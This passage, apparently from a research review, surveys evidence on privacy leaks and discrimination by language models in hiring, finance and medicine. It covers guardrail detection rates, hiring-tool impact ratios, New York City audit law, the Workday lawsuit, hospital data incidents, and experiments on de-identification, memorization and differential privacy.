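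Four freely available guardrails were tested, first with their standard instructions and then with instructions expanded to cover more of the financial categories. A guardrail got credit for flagging an unsafe request even if it named the wrong category.

| Guardrail and instructions | Personal information caught | Confidential disclosure caught | All unsafe requests caught | Ordinary questions flagged |
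|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard, standard | 1% | 1% | 7% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard, expanded | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, standard | 41% | 14% | 22% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, expanded | 38% | 15% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS, standard | 6% | 4% | 17% | 0.5% |
| AEGIS, expanded | 7% | 8% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma, standard | 0% | 1% | 10% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma, expanded | 41% | 24% | 35% | 32.8% |

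ShieldGemma achieved the best detection rates only by flagging a third of the ordinary questions, and it still missed 59% of the requests involving personal information and 76% of those involving confidential disclosures. It flagged harmless business questions more often than requests for confidential information, so in that category it did worse than random flagging. Llama Guard 3 with its standard instructions did much better on personal information, also catching 41% of the unsafe requests but flagging only about one in 649 ordinary questions.

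The guardrails were even weaker on the systems' answers, where a leak would appear. They caught 1% to 12% of unsafe answers across all categories with standard instructions, and at most 25% with expanded instructions. All four guardrails date from 2023 or 2024, so the results do not cover newer ones.

The evidence on discrimination is very limited. The data contain only ten discriminatory requests, because participants were reluctant to write them and the events did not target discrimination. The guardrails caught between zero and six of the ten. Six out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate from about 31% to 83%. The expanded instructions also did not cover discrimination directly.

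These guardrails check one exchange at a time, a more basic problem that a larger sample would not solve. They might flag a remark that someone is too old to deserve their salary. But if a model recommends a loan for one applicant and refuses an otherwise identical applicant of another race, both answers can look proper. Finding the difference requires comparing the two answers, as in a paired test.

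Failure rates from different adversarial tests are hard to compare. About 10.5% of the answers in the financial data were unsafe, compared with a failure rate of 86.5% in Pan and colleagues' medical privacy test. But the financial figure includes answers to thousands of harmless requests and leaves out requests that the systems' own filters blocked, while every request in the medical test was improper. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on mismatched comparisons like this one. A fair comparison would need the same requests, number of attempts and definition of failure.

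## Audits, lawsuits and incidents from systems in use

Most of the tests described so far used cases that researchers wrote or selected. Evidence from systems that professionals already use comes from company audits, court filings and incident reports. It involves real applicants and patients but seldom shows how often leaks or discrimination occur. Hiring is the main exception, because New York City requires some employers to publish how their screening tools treat different groups. Published leak rates for AI systems in use at hospitals, law firms and banks are hard to find, and so are counts of discriminatory recommendations in medicine or lending.

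### A commercial hiring model on real applicants

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compares Match Score, a commercial hiring model, with nine general language models. Match Score belongs to Eightfold, a hiring software company that employs all four researchers. They trained it on past hiring data and describe it as a supervised machine-learning model, so it may not be a language model.

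The sample contained roughly 10,000 real pairs of a candidate and a job from 2023 and 2024. Software removed names, locations and contact details from the résumés before each model rated how well the candidate fitted the job. The general models had no special training for this task, and their prompt included an instruction to ignore race, gender and other protected attributes. The researchers counted a candidate as successful if the employer had, for example, invited them to an on-site interview, made an offer or hired them.

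Anzenberg and colleagues calculated impact ratios by counting candidates as selected if they scored at or above the model's median. The candidates reported their own race and gender. The table gives each model's AUROC for predicting success and its lowest impact ratio for each way of grouping the candidates.

| Model | AUROC | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
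| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.881 | 0.786 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.616 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.74 | 0.907 | 0.667 | 0.666 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

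Match Score ranked candidates more accurately than any of the general models, and its selection rates were much more equal across races. Its lead in accuracy nearly disappeared at the median cutoff, where its F1 score was 0.753 and GPT-4.1's was 0.749. The measure of success may also favour Match Score. If recruiters saw its ratings when they chose whom to interview, some candidates succeeded partly because Match Score had rated them highly. The study does not address this possibility.

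### One ratio against the four-fifths test

GPT-4o's lowest racial ratio compares Native American and Alaska Native candidates, of whom it selected 59.3%, with Asian candidates, of whom it selected 76.6%:

59.3 / 76.6 = 0.774

This ratio is below 0.8, so GPT-4o fails the four-fifths test. It would have passed if it had selected 61.3% of the Native American candidates, two percentage points more than it did. The margin of error is 0.071 in either direction, which puts the true ratio between about 0.70 and 0.85, so the sample is too small to tell whether GPT-4o would pass. Llama 3.1 fails more clearly, because the top of its range is about 0.75.

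Anzenberg and colleagues publish selection rates by group for two of the general models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Both selected Asian candidates most often, so a low racial ratio does not necessarily mean that a model favoured white candidates. GPT-4o selected 68.5% of white candidates and 65.9% of Black candidates, a ratio of 0.96. Every racial group would pass the test with either model if compared with white candidates, though Native American and Hispanic candidates would pass only narrowly with Llama 4.

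The number of groups also affects the lowest ratio. The researchers compared seven racial groups and then 14 combinations of race and gender. Some of these groups are small, so their selection rates vary more by chance, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates will usually be wider among 14 groups than among seven. This may explain part of the drop in the lowest ratio from the racial column to the combined one, which also occurs for Match Score.

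### Why these gaps exceed those in paired tests

In Gao and colleagues' test, racial gaps were at most about three percentage points. GPT-4o's selection rates for real applicants differed by 17 points between racial groups, even though it did not receive their names. The two results are compatible, because an impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates, also reflects differences in the groups' résumés and the jobs they applied for.

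Some of those differences could be relevant to the job. If more of the Asian candidates had applied for jobs that matched their experience, an accurate model would select them more often. Other differences could put a group at an unjustified disadvantage, for example if a model prefers certain universities or turns of phrase. Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the gaps to bias within the language models, but acknowledge that they cannot separate out the effect of who applies for which job. If they had published each group's actual success rate, readers could have checked whether the models exaggerated differences that already existed in employers' decisions.

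Match Score provides some evidence against the innocent explanation. It predicted success better than the general models while selecting racial groups at similar rates, so ranking these candidates accurately did not require large racial gaps. The evidence would be much stronger if an independent study reproduced the result.

### What Local Law 144 audits measure

The Eightfold sample came from data assembled for a bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. The law covers automated tools that employers use to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

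According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city rules apply New York City's AI hiring law only when an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can conclude that the law does not apply.

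The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. It does not have to cover age or disability. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting candidates, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

An impact ratio calculated at the median score can be a poor guide for an employer that interviews only the highest scorers. If two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, and 45% of one group and 55% of the other score above the overall median, the impact ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths test. But if the employer interviews only the top 5% of candidates, it interviews about 3.7% of the first group and 6.3% of the second, a ratio of 0.59. The Eightfold comparison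 may also be a poor guide for such an employer, because GPT-4o "selected" more than two-thirds of the candidates.

### What the published audits found

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching company websites for these audits, because the city keeps no public collection. Their paper, *Auditing the Audits*, analyses 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of those companies use applicant-tracking software.

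At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. An earlier search by Wright and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues cite, seems to give a much better picture: 96% of the 386 ratios in 13 audit reports were above 0.8. Much of the contrast comes from what each study counted. The 13 reports contained an average of about 30 ratios each. If 4% of ratios fell below 0.8 independently of one another, the chance that a report with 30 ratios contained at least one of them would be

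1 − 0.96³⁰ ≈ 71%

All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected a non-white group less than four-fifths as often as a white group. The rest followed no clear pattern.

Employers can use data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so an audit may include few or none of the employer's own applicants. When there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, as happened in 16% of the audit reports. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, so the audit would tend to find equal treatment whatever the tool does.

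### How missing data can change a ratio

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than had provided it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could matter. Let *s* be the number of people selected from a group, *n* the number of people known to belong to it, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between

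*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

For example, a tool might select 50 of 100 known Hispanic applicants, while the most selected group has a rate of 60%, which gives a published ratio of 0.83. If another 100 applicants did not state their ethnicity, the Hispanic selection rate could be from 25% to 75%, and the ratio from 0.42 to 1.25.

With these bounds, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues recognise that this is an extreme case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

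Missing answers also affect the Eightfold results. GPT-4o selected 74.0% of white women and 69.9% of white men but only 68.5% of white candidates overall, so it must have selected white candidates who had not stated their gender less often. The same is true of Native American candidates. Counting only people who stated both race and gender could raise the ratio from 0.774 to as much as 0.84, which would pass.

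### Enforcement of the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The department had found one problem when it checked the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they checked the same companies.

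The department relied mainly on complaints, many of which may never have reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, operators misdirected 75% of them. DLA Piper reports that the department had a workbook for assessing violations and access to the city's technology office, but used neither. The department has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including handling complaints better and asking for demonstrations of the tools.

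The department has since become more aggressive in its enforcement generally. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. Those changes make action under Local Law 144 more likely, but they don't show that the department has penalised anyone under it. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in mid-2025.

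### Mobley v. Workday

A closely watched American lawsuit about automated hiring concerns Workday, which supplies human resources software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. He alleges that employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Other applicants have joined him, and their claims cover race, sex, age and disability.

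Mobley argues that Workday, though not the employer for any of these jobs, is liable because it acted as the employers' agent, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The federal court in San Francisco allowed the case to continue in July 2024. In May 2025, it let people aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that applicants need to meet only a low standard at that stage.

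Judge Rita Lin issued two main rulings in 2026. In March, she rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot sue over hiring practices that affect age groups unequally. She dismissed the California claims of people who lived outside the state, but allowed them to add facts and try again. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that Lin also dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because the complaint did not allege that the software could detect those conditions.

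On 22 June, Judge Lin mostly sided with the applicants in her ruling on the revised complaint. She allowed the California claims because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters in the state. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the ruling on age, according to Law360.

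When Judge Lin allowed these claims to proceed in June, no court had found that Workday discriminated. At that stage, a judge decides whether the alleged facts, if true, would break the law. Lawyers at Duane Morris also stress that the decision was not a final ruling on the merits.

Workday denies the allegations and says its technology considers only job qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability. That would be a strong defense against a claim that it treats applicants differently because of those traits, but it does not settle whether the technology affects some groups worse than others. The general models in the Eightfold comparison did not see candidates' names, race or gender, and most still had low racial impact ratios.

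### What the Workday case could reveal

In the latest filings, dated 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin not to let the applicants sue as a class, which it says could include millions of people. It also asked her to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claims. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

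The job applicants in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* now challenge three Workday features. According to a 2025 court order, Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a résumé and a job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. The tools are not all language models, so a ruling against Workday would not establish that language models discriminate in hiring.

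Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who have joined the age claim. It also points out that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on at least one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because most job applications fail and an applicant could expect rejections from both groups even if the features hurt older people.

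A better comparison would use the rates at which employers advance younger and older applicants. Suppose employers without the features advance 10% of younger applicants and 9% of older ones, while employers with them advance 10% and 6%. Both groups reject older applicants, but the gap between age groups is three points wider where the features are on. Researchers would still need to check that the two groups of employers offered similar jobs. Workday says that the data exchanged in the case do not include applicants' ages, and that the applicants' expert therefore did not analyse age or give an opinion on whether the software caused the rejections.

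Court filings also report that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software during the period at issue, but that number covers the whole platform. The November filings do not show how many applicants the challenged features rejected, or even whether those features scored any particular applicant. The case has therefore not yet produced an impact ratio.

### Names in real ChatGPT requests

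OpenAI came closer to measuring discrimination in ordinary use with a 2024 study of ChatGPT. Its researchers compared the model's answers to real users' requests when the user's name suggested a different sex or race. They used a language model to identify differences that reflected a harmful stereotype, and it flagged about 0.1% of cases overall and up to about 1% for some kinds of task with older models.

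These rates are low partly because many requests to ChatGPT, such as help with a spreadsheet formula, leave little room for stereotypes. The names in the study also belonged to the users, whereas a recruiter's request contains the names of the applicants being judged. An answer can avoid every stereotype and still recommend one of two identical applicants over the other. The study therefore measures how a general chatbot treats its users, but it doesn't show how often professionals receive discriminatory advice about other people. The models it tested are also long out of date.

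### Leaks in outputs and data that staff give away

Many reported AI privacy incidents in hospitals start with an employee. In October 2026, Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients that a worker had uploaded patient data to an AI tool that Johns Hopkins had not approved, as Diaz (2026) reports in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*. Monument Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence after discovering that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions from medical research.

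In both cases, a person sent the information to an outside company. Neither report describes a model revealing it to the wrong reader, so these are not leaks in outputs. A hospital can block unapproved tools or sign a data-protection contract with a supplier, but instructing the model to be discreet would not have prevented either incident. An upload could lead to a leak in an output later if the company trained a model on the records and the model memorized them.

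Ontario's privacy commissioner investigated a case in which an AI notetaker sent notes about hospital patients to the wrong people. It joined an online meeting through the account of a doctor who no longer worked at the hospital, then emailed its notes to everyone on the invitation list, including other former staff. The notes could have been accurate and relevant to the patients' care. Tests like Chim and colleagues', which look for facts that do not belong in a note, would miss this failure because the problem was who received the notes.

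In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot caused it to summarise emails that users had marked as confidential, although their organisations had set rules to prevent this. The incident is harder to classify because the emails were in the users' own sent and draft folders, and Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they were not already allowed to see. If so, the fault broke the rules without revealing anything to a new reader. It would have become a leak if a user had pasted such a summary into a message without noticing where the information came from.

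### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

A rate needs both the number of failures and the number of outputs in which a failure could have occurred. Incident reports provide only part of the first number. Someone has to notice the failure, recognise it as one and report it, and the organisation or a journalist then has to make it public. If a system produces *N* outputs, a share *r* of them contain a leak, and people notice and report a share *d* of the leaks, then

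expected reports = *N* × *r* × *d*

The same number of reports can come from a leaky system that nobody checks or a safer one that staff check closely. Consider two invented hospitals, each producing 100,000 AI-written notes a year:

| | Notes with a leak | Share noticed and reported | Reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospital A | 1,000 (1%) | 1% | 10 |
| Hospital B | 100 (0.1%) | 50% | 50 |

Hospital B reports five times as many leaks, although its system leaks a tenth as often.

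People are even less likely to report discrimination than privacy leaks. A patient who sees another person's diagnosis in their notes can tell that something is wrong, but a rejected applicant usually cannot find out how the same system would have treated someone of a different age or race. Applicants may not know that an employer used AI, which experts cited by Claims Journal give as one reason there have been so few lawsuits.

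A study in the medical journal *JAMA* counted 271 million queries that 952,008 American clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. It did not establish whether the answers were accurate, how often clinicians acted on them, or whether patients benefited. The query count also cannot be used to calculate a meaningful rate of incidents like the one at Monument Health, because nobody knows how many other clinicians entered patients' details without their employers finding out.

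An organisation could estimate its own leak rate by having people check a random sample of outputs and who received each one. Even finding no leaks would be informative if it published the sample size. With no leaks in 300 notes, the true rate is probably below about 1%, and with none in 3,000, below about 0.1%. To measure discrimination, it would need to run paired versions of its own cases through the system or compare outcomes between groups.

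## Experiments on reducing privacy leakage

Developers can remove personal information before training, limit how much of it a model retains during training, or control the model's inputs and outputs during use. Each safeguard misses some leaks. For example, deleting names from old notes before training does not stop a note-taking tool from copying a name out of today's consultation.

### Removing identifiers from notes

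De-identification software looks for names, dates, addresses and other identifiers, then deletes or replaces them. Papers that use language models for this often report near-perfect results. However, *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) found serious problems with reproducing those results and with the usefulness of the cleaned text.

Results from different papers are hard to compare. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) points out that few studies have scored rule-based tools, trained models and language models in the same way on the same clinical notes. Test scores can also be too high when the reference labels are incomplete, because missing an unlabelled identifier doesn't lower the software's score. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports identifiers that both the software and the reference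 labels had missed.

De-identification software can also delete too much; it might mistake "Parkinson" for a surname and remove the name of the disease. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes an open de-identification tool, cites a physician review in which most false detections changed the clinical meaning of the note.

### Re-identifying patients from cleaned notes

Medical notes can still identify a patient after the identifiers listed in HIPAA are removed. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They removed identifiers with Philter, a widely used de-identification tool, and trained BERT to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether their area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. These facts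 were a rough substitute for sex, birth date and postcode, which together single out most Americans.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated an attack on about 17,000 patients whom the model had not seen in training. For each patient, they found everyone in a hospital database who matched the model's predictions and picked one person at random. They picked the right patient 0.34% of the time at the attack's most successful setting. When they replaced the model's predictions with the most common value of each fact, they picked the right patient at most 0.0091% of the time.

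The attack assumed access to labelled training notes from the same hospital system and a database containing every patient. Few outsiders would have either. But a real attacker could use social media or other records to narrow down the matches instead of picking one at random.

Jiang and colleagues overestimate the risk when they apply the 0.34% rate to the 278 million people in American cities and conclude that more than 800,000 would be exposed. The six facts have 2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 5,760 possible combinations. If *n* people share a combination, a random pick is correct with probability 1/*n*, so the expected number of correct picks among those *n* people is at most one. The attack would therefore identify at most 5,760 people on average, however large the population. That is 3.4% of a database of 170,283 patients but only 0.002% of 278 million people.

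The results on location are harder to dismiss. The model predicted a patient's borough with an AUROC of 0.83 from the original notes and 0.78 from the cleaned ones, so de-identification removed only about a seventh of its advantage over guessing. Philter may have missed some identifiers, which could explain part of the remaining advantage. But the diagnosis alone gave an AUROC of 0.59, because illnesses are more common in some neighbourhoods than in others, and a note without the diagnosis would not be medically useful. Jiang and colleagues recommend stricter control over who receives notes with a higher risk of re-identification.

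### Removing repeated text

Models tend to memorize text they see many times, so developers often delete duplicates before training. *Merlin* (2026) cites 2022 work by Katherine Lee and co-authors in which removing exact duplicates from general text cut word-for-word memorization about tenfold. Comparable measurements for models trained on clinical notes are hard to find.

Clinical notes contain plenty of repeated text that could be removed. *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, examined 500 hospital admissions and found that 19.9% of sentences repeated something from earlier in the same admission, including 16.5% that repeated it exactly. Removing only exact copies would leave about one in six of the repeats, and altered copies can contribute almost as much to memorization. Ronaghi and colleagues recovered sensitive passages from several notes about the same patient, which suggests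 that this copying matters for privacy.

Stricter deletion can remove useful records. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) adapts the method to personal data by dropping records that repeat an email address. A hospital that did the same with patients' names could lose most of its follow-up notes.

Deduplication also does little against some attacks. In *AttenMIA* (2026), deduplication barely reduced the success of membership inference on a family of general models. An outsider could still work out that a document was in the training data, even if the model was less likely to reproduce it.

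### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* a set of training records, and *D′* the same set with one record added or removed. Let *S* be any set of possible results, such as all the models that would complete a particular patient's name. Training is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D′* and *S*,

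Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

The privacy budget, epsilon (*ε*), limits how many times more likely any result can become when one record is included in the training data. The limit is 2.7 times when *ε* is 1, 7.4 times when it is 2, and about 400 times when it is 6. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's note was in the training data. Leaving *δ* aside, seeing the model could raise that to at most 73% when *ε* is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 99.8% when it is 6. These are worst cases, and real attackers usually learn much less. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that NIST, the American standards agency, considers an *ε* of 1 or less strong protection in its guidance.

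Delta (*δ*) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers usually set it well below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of records. They do so because a procedure that published one record chosen at random would meet the definition with *ε* = 0 and *δ* = 1/*n*.

The standard way to train a model with this guarantee changes each step of ordinary training:

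1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. Calculate a gradient for each example separately. The gradient gives the change in the model's parameters that would reduce its error on that example fastest.
3. Clip the gradients. If a gradient *g* is longer than a limit *C*, multiply it by *C*/‖*g*‖, which shrinks it to length *C*. Leave shorter ones alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to *C*.
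5. Divide by the size of the batch and update the parameters.

*Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, clipped gradients to a maximum length of 1.5 when training part of a model on chest X-rays. A gradient of length 6 shrinks to a quarter of its size, and one of length 0.9 does not change. Clipping limits how much an unusual patient can change the model, and the noise hides the remaining effect. The privacy loss from every step counts towards the total *ε*.

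Both changes make it harder for the model to learn. The noise matters less in a large batch because it is spread over more examples. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) stresses that the method needs very large batches to produce useful language models. The method is therefore poorly suited to small medical datasets.

After training, users can query the model as often as they like without weakening the privacy guarantee for the training data, but the guarantee does not cover anything they type into a prompt.

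### The cost in diagnostic coding

Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, measured how much private training reduces performance on a routine hospital task, assigning diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. Using 44,778 summaries from MIMIC-III, they compared three private methods for training billion-parameter models to recognise the 50 most common codes. The first trained the model directly on the summaries with clipping and noise. In the second, the model learned from artificial summaries written by a larger private model. In the third, called distillation, it also learned from codes predicted by a second large private model.

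The table gives the F1 score for each method.

| Privacy budget | Direct training | Artificial summaries | Distillation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *ε* = 2 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| *ε* = 4 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| *ε* = 6 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The model trained without differential privacy scored 0.52, and even the best private model scored 37% lower. That private model made about 11 wrong decisions per summary across the 50 codes, compared with about five for the non-private model. It also took 38 to 49 hours to train, instead of three.

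The measured benefit was small. A membership inference attack on the unprotected model had an AUROC of 0.57, and differential privacy reduced this to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The attack did no better at an *ε* of 6 than at 2. A hospital worried only about this attack would give up a lot of accuracy to remove a weak signal, although the formal guarantee also covers stronger attacks that nobody has tried yet.

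The guarantee also applies to one record at a time. If a patient has several notes in the training data, the *ε* values for those notes add up. For a patient with ten notes, an *ε* of 2 per note would become 20, which is almost no formal protection.

### Identifiers that reappear despite the guarantee

In *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026) looked directly for leaked identifiers. They fine-tuned three models on 1,304 clinical notes containing realistic but fake identifiers. They then gave each model key phrases from a note, with the identifiers filtered out, and asked it to write a similar note. The table shows how many of the 1,304 original notes had at least one identifier reappear in the corresponding generated note, averaged over three runs.

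| Model | *ε* = 1 | *ε* = 4 | *ε* = 8 | No differential privacy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 32 | 30 | 29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13 | 16 | 19 | 25 |
| GPT-2 Large | 15 | 20 | 28 | 49 |

Differential privacy made almost no difference to Llama 3.1, which repeated an identifier from about 2% of the notes with or without it. Leakage fell the most for GPT-2, but the model also became much less useful. Its notes included 24% of the requested phrases without differential privacy and only 5% to 6% with it. A model whose output mostly doesn't follow the prompt has fewer chances to repeat anything from the matching note.

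Sarkar and colleagues explain that some leaks remain because the guarantee limits the effect of a whole record, and a model may easily produce a single name in the record without having seen the record. Suppose a model would write a certain employer's name 20% of the time even if it had never seen the patient's note. With an *ε* of 1, the inequality allows that to rise to about 54%. The same guarantee protects a random identity number much better, because a model would almost never guess it.

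Some of the leaks may be guesses. In one of the two published examples, the prompt said that a patient "continues to work at Alaska", and the model described him walking home from Alaska Airlines. In the other, the model signed a letter "Martin Easterling". Martin was the patient's surname, but Easterling was the doctor's surname and was already in the prompt. Running the same prompts through models that had never seen the notes would have shown how many identifiers a model could guess, but the study did not do this.

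The budget itself was also weaker than an *ε* of 1 suggests, because Sarkar and colleagues set *δ* at exactly 1/*n*.

Removing identifiers from the prompts mattered far more than the choice of *ε*. When Sarkar and colleagues stopped filtering identifiers out of the key phrases, the number of affected notes for Llama 3.1 at the strictest setting rose from 27 to 293.

Google's VaultGemma, a general model trained from the start with differential privacy, did better on a different test. Sarkar and colleagues report that it showed no detectable memorization when testers gave it 50 tokens from a training document and checked whether it produced the next 50. This test detects long copied passages, so it would miss a leaked surname.

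### Details that appear only in the input

A hospital might fine-tune a model to write follow-up plans from discharge summaries, which contain patients' names that the plans do not need. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model retains such names even though it never has to write them.

The researchers used 26,306 discharge summaries and 2,553 pathology reports from a Munich hospital, and about 30,000 artificial financial documents. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the model the 50 tokens before a personal detail and checked whether it completed the detail correctly. On the financial documents, the rate of correct completions rose only from 10.0% to 11.3%. These documents reuse stock values such as "John Doe", so a model can guess many of them. On the discharge summaries, the rate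 fell from 0.93% to 0.60%, mainly because the fine-tuned model completed fewer postcodes correctly.

Names in the discharge summaries were very hard to extract. The model completed one name before fine-tuning and about one after. When Szep and colleagues also supplied the first letter of each name, it completed 25 before fine-tuning and an average of 46 after.

The experiments compared differential privacy, unlearning, regularization and direct preference optimization (DPO) as defences. Unlearning trains the finished model to give selected names a lower probability, and regularization does much the same during fine-tuning. DPO trains the finished model to prefer passages with the names masked over the same passages with the names left in. All the results in the table are for the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

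| Training | Accuracy, financial documents | Names completed, financial | Quality of follow-up plans | Names completed, discharge summaries (first letter given) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No fine-tuning | 12% | 3,402 | 0.52 | 25 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87% | 3,601 | 0.72 | 46 |
| Differential privacy (*ε* = 6) | 75% | 3,563 | 0.70 | 27 |
| Unlearning | 76% | 2,717 | 0.70 | 29 |
| Regularization | 81% | 3,297 | 0.68 | 6,841 |
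| DPO | 79% | 2,616 | 0.72 | 31 |

The discharge results for ordinary fine-tuning, differential privacy, unlearning and DPO are averages of three to five training runs. The others come from single runs.

Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best defences removed only about 40% of direct memorization, which matches the fall from 46 completed names to 27 with differential privacy. But a model that had never seen the summaries completed 25 names. Fine-tuning therefore added about 21 completions, and differential privacy removed about 18 of them, or nearly 90%.

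Even this overstates how much leakage there was to prevent. The number of different names barely changed, from 15 before fine-tuning to an average of 14 after it and 13 or 14 with these defences. One of the five ordinary training runs also raised the average number of completions considerably, with 91 compared with an average of 34 for the other four.

Regularization made leakage much worse on the discharge summaries. When the model wasn't given the first letter of a name, it completed names 2,006 times, but only 17 of them were different. The unlearning result for the financial documents is also uncertain, because Szep and colleagues report 4,031 completed names elsewhere in the paper for a model with nearly the same accuracy.

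Differential privacy reduced performance most on the small set of pathology reports, where the F1 score for extracting information fell from 0.86 to 0.55, although the model had not completed any names even without protection. On a larger model with 8 billion parameters, differential privacy did not help with the discharge summaries. When given the first letter, that model completed 50 names with differential privacy and 48 without it. DPO reduced the number to three and lowered the quality of the plans from 0.74 to 0.70. These are single runs, but they suggest that a hospital should not choose a defence based on tests on a much smaller model.

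The results also raise doubts about how much deduplication would help. A name's frequency in the discharge summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when Szep and colleagues trained it with a learning rate about ten times higher.

### Checking access before retrieval

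An access check limits the system's search to documents that the user has permission to see. This protects documents that the system looks up while answering a question, which none of these training methods do. If a receptionist asks about a patient's next appointment, the system can search the calendar and leave out the psychiatric notes, so the model never receives the notes and cannot reveal them, however the request is worded.

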